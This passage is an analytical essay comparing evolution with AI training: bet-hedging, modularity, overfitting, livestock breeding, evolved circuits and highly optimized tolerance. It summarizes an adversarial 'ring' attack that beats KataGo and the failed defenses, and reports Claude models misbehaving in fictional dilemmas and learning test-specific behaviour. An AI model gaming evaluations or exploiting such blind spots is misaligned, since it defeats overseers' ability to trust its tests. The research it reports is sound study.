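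Narrow outputs are equally weak evidence of a single goal. A model that always solves an equation the same way has lost variety in its methods, but it may have no aim beyond the current problem. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much answers differ in meaning, and acknowledge that their method cannot identify which viewpoints a model has lost.

A bet-hedger can also be a coherent maximizer. If its utility is the logarithm of its wealth or of its number of descendants, it will always divide its bets 60/40. An agent whose utility is wealth itself will put everything on the better bet. The two agents have different goals, but both are consistent, so a divided bet is not evidence against maximization.

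Whether hedging looks like maximizing also depends on the unit we consider, such as a single seed or the plant's whole lineage. In an average year, a seed that stays dormant misses a good chance to grow. But the lineage gains from having some dormant seeds, and its mixture of seeds may be exactly the one that maximizes log growth, even though no seed needs to represent that quantity or aim at it.

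DragonGod and others therefore need evidence other than hedging to infer from organisms that AI systems will not be maximizers. They would have to find choices that no single utility function can rank, such as an animal repeatedly giving up food to swap A for B, B for C and C for A. Dormant seeds and divided broods do not show this pattern.

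## Does varied training data do what a changing environment does?

A changing environment can produce a single design that works in all its conditions, but only if those conditions have something in common and change at a suitable pace. In simulations of evolution, slow changes tend to produce specialists, and conditions with conflicting demands produce poor compromises. Varied training data can also produce general designs, and engineers use it for that purpose. But lineages of organisms keep facing new conditions and die out if they cannot cope, whereas a trained model has learned only from the conditions in its data until someone retrains it.

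### Goals that share parts

A modular design consists of parts that work fairly independently, as an animal's organs do. *Evolution of Modularity*, a post on LessWrong, notes that organisms are modular, while designs produced by genetic algorithms usually aren't. Both arise through variation and selection, so those alone don't explain the difference.

In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon tested whether a certain kind of change in the environment could explain it. They evolved simulated circuits of NAND gates, components that output "false" only when both inputs are "true". A circuit's fitness was the share of possible inputs for which it gave the right output.

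One goal for a circuit with four inputs is to output "true" when exactly one of the first two inputs is true *and* exactly one of the last two is true. Another goal replaces "and" with "or". The two goals require different outputs for 8 of the 16 possible input combinations, so a circuit that is perfect for one goal scores 50% just after a switch to the other. But both goals need the same two comparisons, one within each pair of inputs. If a circuit makes each comparison in a separate part, it can adapt by changing only the part that combines the results.

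*The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (Lorenz, Jeng and Deem, 2012) reviews studies of circuits that evolved under fixed and changing goals. Under one fixed goal, circuits did not become modular, and those that started out modular quickly became less so. When the goal kept changing but the subproblems stayed the same, modular circuits evolved, and they evolved faster than under a fixed goal. Random changes of goal produced no modularity and sped up evolution less. In a follow-up study, switching between goals with shared subproblems sped up evolution most when the goals were complex, perhaps because each switch dislodged populations stuck on minor fitness peaks. Random changes helped only in some cases.

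These results do not seem to depend on sex. *Facilitated Variation* (2008) evolved circuits in the same way and got its results whether or not the genomes exchanged parts. That makes the results more relevant to AI training, which has no such exchange.

Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, reduced the idea to equations in which fitness falls with errors and, slightly, with the size of the numbers that make up the design. A small example of the same form shows how this works. Suppose a design has two adjustable numbers, a and b, and its output is

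a × x + b × y

In environment 1, x and y are both 1 and the best output is 1, so any design with a + b = 1 is perfect. If fitness falls in proportion to a² + b², the fittest of these designs is a = b = 0.5. In environment 2, x is 1, y is −1 and the best output is still 1, so the fittest perfect design is a = 0.5, b = −0.5. Only a = 1, b = 0 is perfect in both environments, and it ignores y, which has nothing to do with the right answer.

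The general design has twice the penalty of either specialist (1² + 0² = 1, against 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5). If the environment stops changing, selection therefore moves the population back toward a specialist. Lorenz and colleagues report that modularity also declines in the full model once the goals stop varying.

Now suppose that environment 2 has the same x and y as environment 1 but requires an output of −1. No design gives the right output in both. A population can adapt again after each change, or it can settle on a + b = 0, which always outputs 0 and suits neither environment. Lorenz and colleagues report that random goals in the full model usually lead to "evolutionary confusion".

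Evidence from living organisms is weaker. An analysis of bacteria found that species from more variable habitats had more modular networks of chemical reactions, as expected from the simulations. *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?* (2013) questions that finding.

### Memorizing targets or learning a family

A design can also do well in every past environment and still do badly in a new one. Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) studied this problem in *How evolution learns to generalise*, using a simulated gene network.

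Their organism has 16 traits, four in each of four parts. The researchers draw it as an insect with antennae, front wings, hind wings and a tail. Each part has two useful forms, such as wings present or absent, which gives 16 useful combinations. Half of these are exact opposites of the other half. The researchers set aside the opposites, leaving a family of eight.

The genome contains the starting level of each trait in the embryo and a table of connections through which traits strengthen or suppress one another as the embryo develops. Selection acts only on the adult, whose fitness is essentially the share of its traits that match the current target. At each step the computer mutates the genome slightly and keeps the change if fitness rises. Connections change much more slowly than starting levels.

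Kouvaris and colleagues evolved this organism on three members of the family, switching from one target to the next at regular intervals. To see what the connections had learned, the researchers froze them, generated 5,000 random embryos and recorded the adults that developed. The initial connections had produced every possible pattern equally often. After 24 million generations, how often each pattern appeared depended on how fast the target had changed.

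| Generations between switches | Patterns that embryos developed into |
|---|---|
| 2 | One pattern, which matched none of the targets |
| 40,000 | All three targets and, less often, three other members of the family |
| 2 million | The first two targets |
| 4 million | The first target only |

With very fast switching, the organism acquired the most common form of each part, such as front wings if two of the three targets had them. This pattern does best on average but is not exactly right in any environment. With very slow switching, the connections became so specialized for the first target that the organism could not develop into the others. Intermediate speeds gave the best results, but no switching speed produced the whole family.

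The researchers then held the interval at 20,000 generations and followed the organism over time. At first, its connections fitted both the three targets and the whole family increasingly well. Later, their fit to the three targets kept improving while their fit to the whole family got worse. Machine-learning researchers call this overfitting, which happens when a model picks up accidental features of its training examples and therefore performs worse on new ones.

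With only three targets, any two parts of the insect will be correlated by accident, even though the parts vary independently in the family. Two parts can match in none, one, two or all three of the targets, so their correlation is −1, −1/3, 1/3 or 1, but never zero. Traits within a part always go together. A network that keeps only its strongest connections will therefore tend to learn the real rule, unless two parts happen to match in all three targets or differ in all three.

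Kouvaris and colleagues tried three remedies from machine learning, each of which also has a biological counterpart.

*Noise.* They changed the target slightly at random in every generation. This made the organism produce the untrained members of the family somewhat more often, but it only delayed the overfitting.

A penalty on strong connections reduced fitness in proportion to the square of each connection's strength. This helped about as much as noise did and prevented the overfitting, much like stopping evolution at the best moment.

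In another condition, fitness fell in proportion to the strength of the connections, which favors having fewer of them. The organism then produced all eight members of the family, including one it could not produce under any of the other conditions.

The two penalties act differently on weak connections. When the penalty is proportional to a connection's strength, shrinking the connection from 0.02 to 0.01 reduces the penalty as much as shrinking it from 1.00 to 0.99. When the penalty is proportional to the square of the strength, the second change reduces it about 66 times as much as the first. A squared penalty therefore restrains strong connections but barely affects weak, accidental ones, which a proportional penalty removes. The penalty also has to be moderate, because when Kouvaris and colleagues raised it too far, the organism learned nothing.

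Connections that had learned the family also helped the organism adapt. The researchers froze the connections again and let only the starting levels evolve toward each of the eight patterns. Organisms that had evolved with noise or either cost reached the patterns sooner than those that had evolved without them, and the organisms with few connections improved most.

This effect should carry over to AI training more easily than survival of the flattest does. Kouvaris and colleagues modeled the population as a single average genome, so the result doesn't depend on competition between lineages. But it is little independent evidence about AI, because they took their predictions from machine learning and tested them on a simulation that works much like a neural network. The study supports the view that evolution can generalize for the same reasons that trained networks do.

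Developers of language models often use weight decay, which resembles the squared penalty that helped only modestly here. They also have far more than three examples. The typical accidental correlation between two unrelated features is about 1/√n in n varied examples, or about 0.01 in 10,000. Variety can therefore provide much of the benefit that the insects got from a penalty on connections, but it does not help with a coincidence that holds throughout the data.

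### How much variation is best

Robot controllers that must work on unfamiliar ground are a more practical test. In *Moderate Environmental Variation Promotes the Evolution of Robust Solutions*, Milano, Carvalho and Nolfi (2017) evolved small neural networks to balance two poles on a moving cart. They varied the ground's slope between 0 and 15 degrees, along with its friction and the cart's starting position. The networks had sensors for slope and friction.

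Each network's fitness was its average performance over a set of trials with different conditions. In one version of the experiment, the researchers used the same set throughout. In another they drew a new set every generation, and in a third every 100 generations. They then tested the evolved networks in 1,000 random conditions.

Networks that evolved with a fixed set of trials did worst, however many trials the set contained. Their best results required 200 trials, whereas 25 were enough when the conditions changed over the generations. Adding trials beyond 200 made the results worse, possibly because running more trials per network means testing fewer networks with the same amount of computing.

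Changing the set every 100 generations worked better than changing it every generation. In another comparison, intervals from 10 to 200 generations gave similar results, and both faster and slower change did worse. Milano and colleagues checked whether changing conditions had helped only by occasionally producing an easy environment. They put copies of the same populations into 100 different environments and found none that was especially helpful to evolution. They explain that new conditions let more mutations survive, but selection then needs a stable period to pick out the useful ones.

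AI training should also benefit more from a fixed but varied set of conditions than from a single condition, and more from fresh conditions than from a fixed set. A network that keeps getting new examples has less opportunity to memorize old ones. The advantage of changing the conditions only occasionally may not carry over, because gradient descent does not need time for useful mutations to arise by chance.

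### Robust individuals and adaptable lineages

Milano and colleagues distinguish robust designs, which work in new conditions immediately, from flexible ones, which can evolve to suit new conditions within a few generations. Kashtan and Alon's logic circuits were flexible. When the goal changed, they performed badly until mutations rewired them, so the lineage could adapt but an individual circuit could not.

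Canino-Koning, Wiser and Ofria (2019), in *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration*, evolved digital organisms in constant environments and in environments that alternated between two states. Under harsh alternation, the populations repeatedly shrank to a few survivors. These lineages kept disabled remnants of code for abilities they had gained and then lost, and a mutation could easily switch them from traits that suited one state to traits that suited the other. But they had little diversity and had become specialized in switching between those two states, and lineages from milder alternation adapted better to entirely new environments.

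A population can also retain old abilities that its best member has lost. In *Lifelong Evolution of Swarms*, Leuzzi, Jones and colleagues (2025) evolved controllers for a group of five simulated robots that had to collect boxes of a target color, which changed from time to time. The best controller for the new color did badly on the old one, but other controllers in the population still did well on it and helped the population readapt. A population scores well on this measure if even one member retains the old ability, but evolution needs only that one member to recover the ability when the old task returns.

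A deployed AI model is a single design, so it resembles the best controller more than the population. Unless someone trains it further, it stays the same when conditions change. Leuzzi and colleagues reduced forgetting in their best controllers by adding a term to the evolutionary process to protect earlier knowledge, but the controllers lost some performance on the new task.

### Three ways of varying the training data

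Developers normally shuffle a model's training data, so each batch contains many kinds of example and the conditions change at every step. In the insect simulation, the fastest switching produced a compromise that matched none of the targets. Training avoids this mainly because a network receives cues. The simulated insects had no information about their current target and had to develop the same way for every target. A language model receives the preceding text, so it can learn to continue a recipe differently from a legal contract. Gradient steps are also small, which lets improvements on many kinds of example accumulate together.

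Shuffled training has a closer biological parallel in the model from *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (2010). In this model, one genome has to produce different patterns of gene activity in different conditions, as an animal's genome does in different organs. Modularity evolves because it lets the genome add a new pattern without disrupting an old one, and the environment doesn't have to fluctuate over time.

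Training in stages, such as pretraining followed by RL, is more like slow switching. Neural networks that train on one task after another often lose the earlier skill, which is called catastrophic forgetting. The insects under slow switching had the opposite problem, since they kept the first target and never learned the later ones. Both failures come from meeting conditions one at a time, and mixing old examples into later training helps networks avoid forgetting. Hoy and colleagues found that training with GRPO does not always cause forgetting, even without these old examples.

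Robot engineers add variation deliberately. Training a robot in a simulator is cheap and safe, but simulators are never quite accurate, and a controller tuned to one may fail on a real machine. Engineers randomize the simulator's properties, such as friction, weight and lighting, so that reality resembles one more variation. In 2017 Josh Tobin and colleagues trained a network this way, using only simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. The network could then locate real objects to within about 1.5 centimeters.

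In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube. The training simulator began with a single set of conditions and widened the range whenever the controller did well enough. The real hand kept working when researchers put a rubber glove on it or tied two of its fingers together, though it completed only 20% of the hardest scrambles. The controller had a memory and seemed to use its first few movements to infer the hand's properties, which let it adapt within a single attempt without further training.

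Randomized simulation has since become routine for walking robots. In 2025, Younggyo Seo, Carmelo Sferrazza and colleagues reported in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* that they could train a walking controller for a humanoid robot in 15 minutes on one graphics processor. Their simulator varied the robot's physical properties, roughened the ground and pushed the robot at random. The trained controllers then worked on real robots of two different models.

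Randomization has a drawback, as hedging does in organisms. Tairan He and colleagues argued in *ASAP*, also from 2025, that it can make a robot overly cautious and less agile. For athletic movements such as jumps, they instead recorded how the real robot's motion differed from the simulation, corrected the simulator and trained the controller further. This fits the controller more closely to one set of conditions, which makes sense if engineers can measure them.

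These robots are good evidence that varied training can produce environmental robustness without a population, mutation or extinction. But the engineers chose what to vary, so a controller trained on many kinds of floor may still be unable to handle a staircase.

### What happens after training

Organisms face conditions that nobody chose. A lineage meets new parasites, climates and competitors for as long as it exists, and each one eliminates some of the variants that cannot cope with it.

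*Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* (2009) describes a simulation of this process in which logic circuits evolved toward different goals in different places. According to a summary by Lorenz and colleagues, the circuits became highly optimized but not modular when every local population survived. When some local populations died out, modular circuits emerged, probably because their descendants could adapt quickly to the vacated places. Unlike in the earlier circuit experiments, the exchange of genetic material was very important.

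A finished model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it. A failure affects the design only if developers notice it, choose to correct it, add suitable examples to the training data and train the model again. Companies do this regularly, so model families have something like a continuing history in changing conditions. But correcting one failure may leave similar ones in place.

### Superhuman Go programs with a blind spot

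The board game Go is an unusually clear test of this last point. Two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, one of the strongest programs, learned mainly by playing an enormous number of games against itself. Its experience was far more varied than any human's, but all of the variety came from its own style of play.

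In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues published *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They used RL to train an opponent solely to beat one fixed version of KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though human amateurs could easily beat the opponent.

The opponent won with a trick rather than by playing well in the ordinary sense. It let KataGo's stones form a ring around a small group of the opponent's stones, then slowly surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo didn't treat the ring as in danger until it was too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

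Rings like this probably appear too rarely in KataGo's games against itself for training to correct the mistake. Its way of judging large groups worked in almost all the positions it saw, and nothing in them distinguished the rule it had learned from the correct one. In terms of the insect simulation, KataGo had learned a coincidence that held throughout its data.

KataGo's developers added positions from the attack to its training data, which protected it from the original attacker but left it vulnerable to new ones. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this defense and two others in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* For the second defense, they alternated between training new attackers and training KataGo against them, for nine rounds. For the third, they replaced KataGo's network with a different type, a vision transformer. They then trained a new attacker against each defense.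 These attackers won 91% of games against the developers' version, 81% against the version from the nine rounds and 78% against the vision transformer. Most of the successful attacks were again variations on the ring.

KataGo remains far stronger than people in normal games, and an attacker that can practice endlessly against a fixed opponent is a harsher test than ordinary play. Parasites are a comparable case in biology, since they evolve to exploit their hosts' weaknesses. This pressure does not always make hosts more modular. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015) simulated hosts and parasites evolving against each other, and modularity did not increase under any combination of settings, even when only half of the host's traits mattered to the contest. An opponent keeps changing what a system must adapt to, but the changes need not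 share a structure that a general design could use.

The Go results are evidence against the idea that exposure to failure is enough to make a design robust. But nine rounds of attack and defense are few compared with the history of any parasite and its host, so the results don't show that a longer process would fail. Tseng and colleagues saw a need for both more diverse training and defenses that generalize better from previous attacks.

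### Easy questions that models miss

General-purpose models train on much more varied data than a Go program does, but people can find their mistakes without searching for an attack. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, so the exam also tests whether a model that answers one variant correctly can answer the others.

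The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and variants, the models' average fell to about 86%. All five still succeeded at least some of the time on every family, so they had the necessary abilities but did not apply them reliably.

Random errors alone would cause part of this fall. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). A drop to 86% is not much larger than that, so it does not show that small changes to a question are especially confusing for these models. The drop still matters in practice, because someone who relies on a model for a long series of simple tasks needs all of them to succeed.

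The choice of questions also affects the scores. Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries. They also looked for questions where a wrong answer would seem absurd. A random sample of easy questions would presumably give higher scores, so the exam doesn't measure how often models fail at simple tasks in everyday use.

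The filter was not very strict, however. Five models tried each question four times, making 20 attempts. If every attempt had a 3% chance of error, a question would still have a 46% chance of causing at least one mistake and passing the filter. The earlier models may therefore have nearly always answered some of the questions that passed correctly, which would help explain the high scores on a single try.

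Visual perception accounted for 73% of the remaining wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text and symbols. This clustering suggests a weakness in how the models process images rather than random error, but the exam does not show whether more varied training images would fix it or whether the networks need a different design.

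## What changes when people choose the objective?

Nobody chose fitness as a target for organisms, and an organism's fitness changes with the climate, the food supply, and its rivals and parasites. Developers choose the objective of an AI training run and can revise it when a model turns out badly. Animal breeding and evolved electronics lie between the two. Variation in both is as undirected as in nature, but people decide what to select for, so these cases help show which weaknesses of evolved designs come from having no designer.

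### Fitness and written objectives

A design can lose fitness without changing. Suppose parasites adapt to whichever type of host is most common, so that a type's fitness is 1 minus half its share of the population. If one type makes up 10% of the population and another makes up 90%, the rare type has a fitness of 0.95 and the common type has 0.55. The rare type's fitness falls as it spreads, until each type makes up half the population and has a fitness of 0.75.

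A training objective usually stays the same during a run. In pretraining, a given set of weights would have the same loss on the same text in the first hour as in the last. Self-play, the method used to train KataGo, is a partial exception. The opponent improves along with the model, so a strategy that wins early may lose later, even though the rules of Go and the reward for winning don't change.

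When the objective stays fixed, training has time to fit a model closely to the conditions the objective covers, much as bacteria adapt to a flask. But developers can also add a test for a danger that no model has met yet, whereas natural selection cannot favor resistance to a parasite before the parasite arrives, except as a side effect of selection for something else.

### Livestock bred for production

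*Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals* (Rauw, Kanis and colleagues, 1998) draws on more than 100 publications about poultry, pigs and dairy cows. Chickens raised for meat gained about 10 grams a day in 1960 and 45 grams a day in 1996, and they needed about a quarter less feed for each gram gained. Genetic selection accounted for 85–90% of the increase in body weight. The table compares some of the animals bred for production with others that were not, or that were bred for low weight.

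| Animals | Problem | Selected for production | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meat chickens | Death by 42 days of age | 9.7% | 2.2% |
| Meat chickens | Abnormal growth of the leg bone | 47.5% | 1.2% |
| Meat chickens | Defective eggs | 17.1% | 2.4% |
| Turkeys | Death in an outbreak of a bacterial disease | 11.8% | 1.6% |
| Boars | Weak hind legs | 41.5% | 28.1% |
| Holstein cows | Days from calving to next conception | 217 | 74 |

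Some of these comparisons are weak. The chickens in the first two rows came from a 1991 commercial strain and an unselected line dating from 1957, which did not have the same ancestors. The Holstein figures come from only 20 cows. In a much larger experiment on Jersey cows, the figures were 110 days and 99 days. Several dairy studies also found no effect on particular diseases. The evidence is strongest for poultry, which breeders had selected most intensely and almost entirely for weight.

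Breeders selected for weight regardless of how the chickens gained it, and the chickens gained it partly by losing control of their appetite. Researchers force-fed day-old chicks from lines selected for high and low weight. The light chicks could take in 150% more than they ate voluntarily, but the heavy chicks were already eating as much as their guts could hold. Damage to the hypothalamus, a part of the brain that helps regulate hunger, made hens of the light line obese but had no such effect on the heavy line. Selection had apparently already disabled the mechanism that makes a chicken stop eating.

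Geneticists predict side effects of this kind from the genetic correlation between two traits, which measures how far the same genes influence both. If breeders select for trait 1, trait 2 changes in each generation by

change in trait 2 = i × h₁ × h₂ × r × σ₂

Here i measures how strictly the breeders select, r is the genetic correlation between the traits, and σ₂ is the typical variation in trait 2. h₁ and h₂ are the square roots of the traits' heritabilities, the shares of their variation that are genetic. Suppose farmers breed only from the top 20% of their cows by milk yield, which makes i about 1.4. Let the heritability be 0.3 for milk yield and 0.05 for the time a cow takes to conceive, with a genetic correlation of 0.5 and a typical variation of 40 days in the time to conceive. That time then grows by about 3.4 days per generation, although nobody selected for it. Lande's equation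 predicts the same kind of side effect in wolves that become heavier because selection favors long legs.

The formula does not explain why the side effects are so often harmful. Rauw and colleagues use a theory by Goddard and Beilharz to explain this. An animal divides limited resources among everything it does, but its fitness is the product of several components. Suppose a sow can divide ten units of resources between the number of litters she has and the size of each litter. Five litters of five give 25 piglets, while two litters of eight give 16. Natural selection therefore favors a balance, but a breeder who looks only at litter size will choose the sow with two litters of eight.

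In this theory, the traits that breeders leave out of the goal lose resources first, and the animal has less in reserve for unexpected stress. High-yielding Western dairy breeds, for instance, cannot maintain their usual yields and stay healthy and fertile when they face tropical heat, poorer feed and more disease. Better feed and cleaner housing can hide the problem, but *The impact of genetic selection for increased milk yield on the welfare of dairy cows* points out that they help only until resources become limited again.

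Rauw and colleagues advised breeders to add health and a long productive life to their breeding goals and to accept slower gains in production. Dairy breeders later did much of this. According to a breeding textbook on Groen Kennisnet, a Dutch education site, the decline in cows' fertility became apparent around 2000, and breeders then shifted their attention from milk toward health and reproduction. From about 2010 they could predict a calf's traits from its DNA, which made it easier to improve several traits together.

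García-Ruiz and colleagues (2016) measured the results for Holsteins in the United States. Genetic trends in fertility, lifespan and udder health had been close to zero and became clearly favorable, while yields rose even faster than before. The trade-off was therefore weaker than the resource theory might suggest. A genetic correlation of 0.5 leaves three quarters of the genetic variation in fertility unrelated to milk yield (1 − 0.5²), and breeders can use that part once they measure fertility. Some of the damage remains, however, and Huber (2024) reviews the production diseases of farm animals and the bodily changes behind them.

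The resource theory is a poor guide to AI training because a neural network has no fixed supply of food to divide among its abilities, and practice on one task can improve another. The more general lesson applies better: selection for a measured trait also changes traits nobody measures, and people can often reverse an unwanted change after they notice it and add the affected trait to the goal.

### Thompson's circuits

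In the 1990s Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used artificial evolution to design an electronic circuit on a reconfigurable chip, a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections a computer can rewrite (Thompson, 1996, *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*). The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone by outputting a steady high voltage for one and a steady low voltage for the other. It had no clock. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, roughly 100,000 times faster than the tones vary, and many people thought the task was impossible.

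Thompson used 100 cells, and a string of 1,800 bits described their layout. He began with 50 random strings. In each generation the computer loaded each string onto the chip in turn, played ten bursts of tone, and scored the string by the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. The best string survived unchanged. Offspring of high-scoring parents filled the other 49 places, with an average of 2.7 random changes each.

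Thompson had to adjust even this simple objective. Circuits that merely connected the input to the output could get a few points from small electrical effects, and evolution got stuck on them, so he recalibrated the score to give such circuits nothing.

After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit worked without visible errors and needed only 32 of the 100 cells. Some of these 32 had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson froze them. He suggested that they acted on their neighbors through the power supply or electromagnetic effects. A human designer would have avoided such effects because they vary from chip to chip.

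Thompson's evolved circuit worked across the 10 °C range of temperatures to which the chip had been exposed during evolution, centered on about 31 °C. It began to make errors at 23.5 °C and 43 °C. When Thompson moved the best circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and evolution restored perfect performance in 100 generations. This quick recovery required a population of circuits, and a user would have had only one.

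This narrowly optimized circuit evolved by mutation and selection, and it may even have been robust to mutation. Thompson had found earlier that populations like this one can evolve toward designs that mutations rarely harm. He thought this might explain why so few cells mattered, since a change to an unused cell does no damage. If he was right, pressure for mutational robustness made the circuit smaller without making it less sensitive to temperature.

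Thompson proposed scoring each circuit on about ten chips at different temperatures and voltages, and he returned to the problem in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998). According to Gordon and Bentley's *On Evolvable Hardware*, he took the final population from the first experiment and let it evolve further on five chips kept at the extremes of the conditions he wanted the circuit to tolerate, including temperature, power supply and position on the chip. Some robustness evolved in four out of five cases. Mutation and selection worked as before, and only the test conditions changed.

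Testing on a sample of conditions does not always work. Gordon and Bentley contrast Thompson's success with experiments by Julian Miller, in which circuits scored on a sample of inputs did not become general. They also describe circuits that John Koza's team evolved in a simulator at exactly 27 °C. The team could not build many of them because the simulator allowed currents that real components could not carry. Engineers can repeat the process when conditions change, but only if someone knows about the change. Tech Briefs describes a NASA project in which a simulated logic gate that had evolved at 27 °C worked badly at 180 °C, and a second round of evolution at 180 °C largely restored it.

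### Is AI training more like breeding?

Some writers on AI forums argue that training resembles selective breeding more than natural selection, because developers choose the training data and rewards much as breeders control animals' surroundings and decide which ones have offspring. The usual argument from evolution is that selection optimized humans for leaving descendants, yet humans use contraception. On the breeding view, this is the wrong comparison because nobody steered human evolution. People did steer the evolution of dogs, and most breeds rarely attack people without provocation.

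On the hopeful reading, developers might even get closer to what they want than dog breeders did. A breeder has to wait for useful variants to appear, while gradient descent adjusts every weight directly. A network can also learn complicated ideas, such as what is good for a person, that a genome is too small to encode.

*The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, presents both sides of this dispute. Simplicia, the optimist, expects that dogs bred for both intelligence and loyalty would stay roughly loyal even after they became smarter than humans. Doomimir, the pessimist, grants that natural selection and gradient descent differ but thinks his main lesson still holds. Both processes select for outward results, and he believes this does not determine what the resulting mind wants.

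Doomimir adds that breeding often produces traits the breeders didn't want. When experimenters selected insects for small populations, the insects evolved to eat one another's larvae rather than to have fewer young. When breeders selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop, they got aggressive hens that made their neighbors less productive.

Simplicia answers that such results surprise only people who haven't thought about what they are selecting for. For example, a hen can lay more eggs than her neighbors by bullying them. She also argues that developers can supervise a model far more closely than evolution supervised humans, because they can use billions of examples of the right output instead of a count of descendants.

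In 1996 William Muir reported an experiment in which he selected hens by the performance of their whole family group in a shared cage. Under this rule, a hen gained nothing by harming her sisters. Within a few generations, yearly deaths fell from 68% to about 9%, and the number of eggs per hen rose from 91 to 237. Muir still relied on blind variation, but he scored family groups instead of individual hens.

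On robustness, Doomimir is right that many designs can earn the same score under test conditions and behave differently elsewhere, whichever optimizer is used. Thompson's first score, for example, could not show whether a circuit relied on a temperature of 31 °C. But the optimizer does influence which of the designs with equal scores it finds. Large mutations favor flat optima and very small ones do not, so it is too strong to say that differences between optimizers never matter.

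Dogs are weaker evidence than they seem. People bred them for life in human homes and on farms, and they behave well there. We can infer little from this about how they would act in a position of power, which no breeder ever tested.

### Training on cases and training on reasons

Developers, unlike breeders, can train a model on written explanations of why it should behave in a certain way. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested this kind of training in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), using older Claude models that they evaluated in fictional ethical dilemmas.

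Training on cases similar to the test improved the models' scores on that test but not their results on separate behavioral audits, so the models had apparently learned something specific to the test. Other kinds of training carried over better. When the researchers trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehavior on the test fell to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, also helped, as did training on stories about AIs behaving well.

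As in Thompson's two experiments, a narrow test produced a narrow result. Thompson's remedy was to widen the test conditions, while Kutasov and colleagues got their best result from material that looked quite unlike the test. Natural selection has no obvious counterpart to the second remedy, because a genome cannot learn from an explanation.

A near-zero rate on one test does not mean that the problem is solved. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. So developers often produce only a narrow change, even when they choose the objective, know about the problem and can explain what they want.

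### Highly optimized tolerance

Whether people or natural selection produced a design may matter less than the breeding debate assumes. In 1999 the physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle proposed the theory of highly optimized tolerance. According to the theory, when any process tunes a complex system to perform well despite expected disturbances, the system becomes robust to those disturbances but fragile to rare or new ones and to flaws in its own layout.

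Their main example is a forest on a square grid, where each square holds a tree or is empty. Now and then a spark lands on a square. If it hits a tree, the fire burns every tree connected to that one through neighboring trees. The yield is the share of squares with trees minus the average share that a fire burns.

If a forester plants trees at random on a grid, the yield rises with density until trees fill about 59% of the squares. Above that density, connected trees stretch across the whole grid and a single spark can destroy most of them. A forester who chooses where to plant can get a much higher yield by growing dense blocks with narrow firebreaks between them. The best layout has small blocks where sparks are common and large blocks where they are rare.

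The cost of this tuning shows up even in a single row of 1,000 squares. Suppose one half of the row is dry and gets 80% of the sparks, while the wet half gets 20%, and one empty square is enough to stop a fire. If the blocks in one half are c squares long, the firebreaks there use up about 500/c squares, and a fire burns about c trees. With a share p of the sparks in that half,

average loss = 500/c + p × c

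This is lowest when c = √(500/p), which gives blocks of 25 in the dry half and 50 in the wet half. The table compares this layout with equal blocks of 32 throughout, first with the expected sparks and then after the climate reverses. It counts both firebreaks and burned trees.

| Layout | Loss with 80% of sparks in the first half | Loss with 80% in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks of 25, then 50 | 60 | 75 |
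| Blocks of 32 throughout | 63 | 63 |

Compared with the even layout, the narrowly optimized tuned layout saves 3 squares in the expected climate but loses 12 more in the reversed one. The even layout is the hedged design. Both are also sensitive to small flaws. A single tree growing in a firebreak joins two blocks and doubles the size of the fires there, whereas one extra tree in a sparse random forest usually makes no difference.

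Evolution can produce the same kind of layout. In *Mutation, specialization, and hypersensitivity in highly optimized tolerance* (2002), Tong Zhou, Carlson and Doyle let populations of forests evolve by random mutation and selection for yield. The forests developed firebreaks without a planner, and they became specialized for where sparks usually fell and very sensitive to changes in that pattern.

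The theory fits several systems that biologists and engineers have studied. Modern meat chickens grow extremely well in a heated shed with unlimited feed, but often die when an infection gets in. KataGo, a Go program, is weak against rings of stones, a pattern that almost never came up in its training.

The contrast between robust organisms and narrow machines is weaker than it seems. Organisms look robust partly because their ancestors lived through many kinds of disturbance, and they can be just as fragile as machines when they face something new. Island birds that evolved without ground predators, for instance, often have no defense against rats.

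But the theory assumes a process that optimizes thoroughly, and the result still depends on the objective. Mark Newman, Michelle Girvan and J. Doyne Farmer showed in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* (2002) that a forester who especially dislikes large fires will choose a layout in which disastrous fires are far less likely, giving up some average yield. A designer can choose this tradeoff directly, while natural selection produces something similar only in particular circumstances, such as when a bad year affects a whole lineage at once.

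### Limits on any controller

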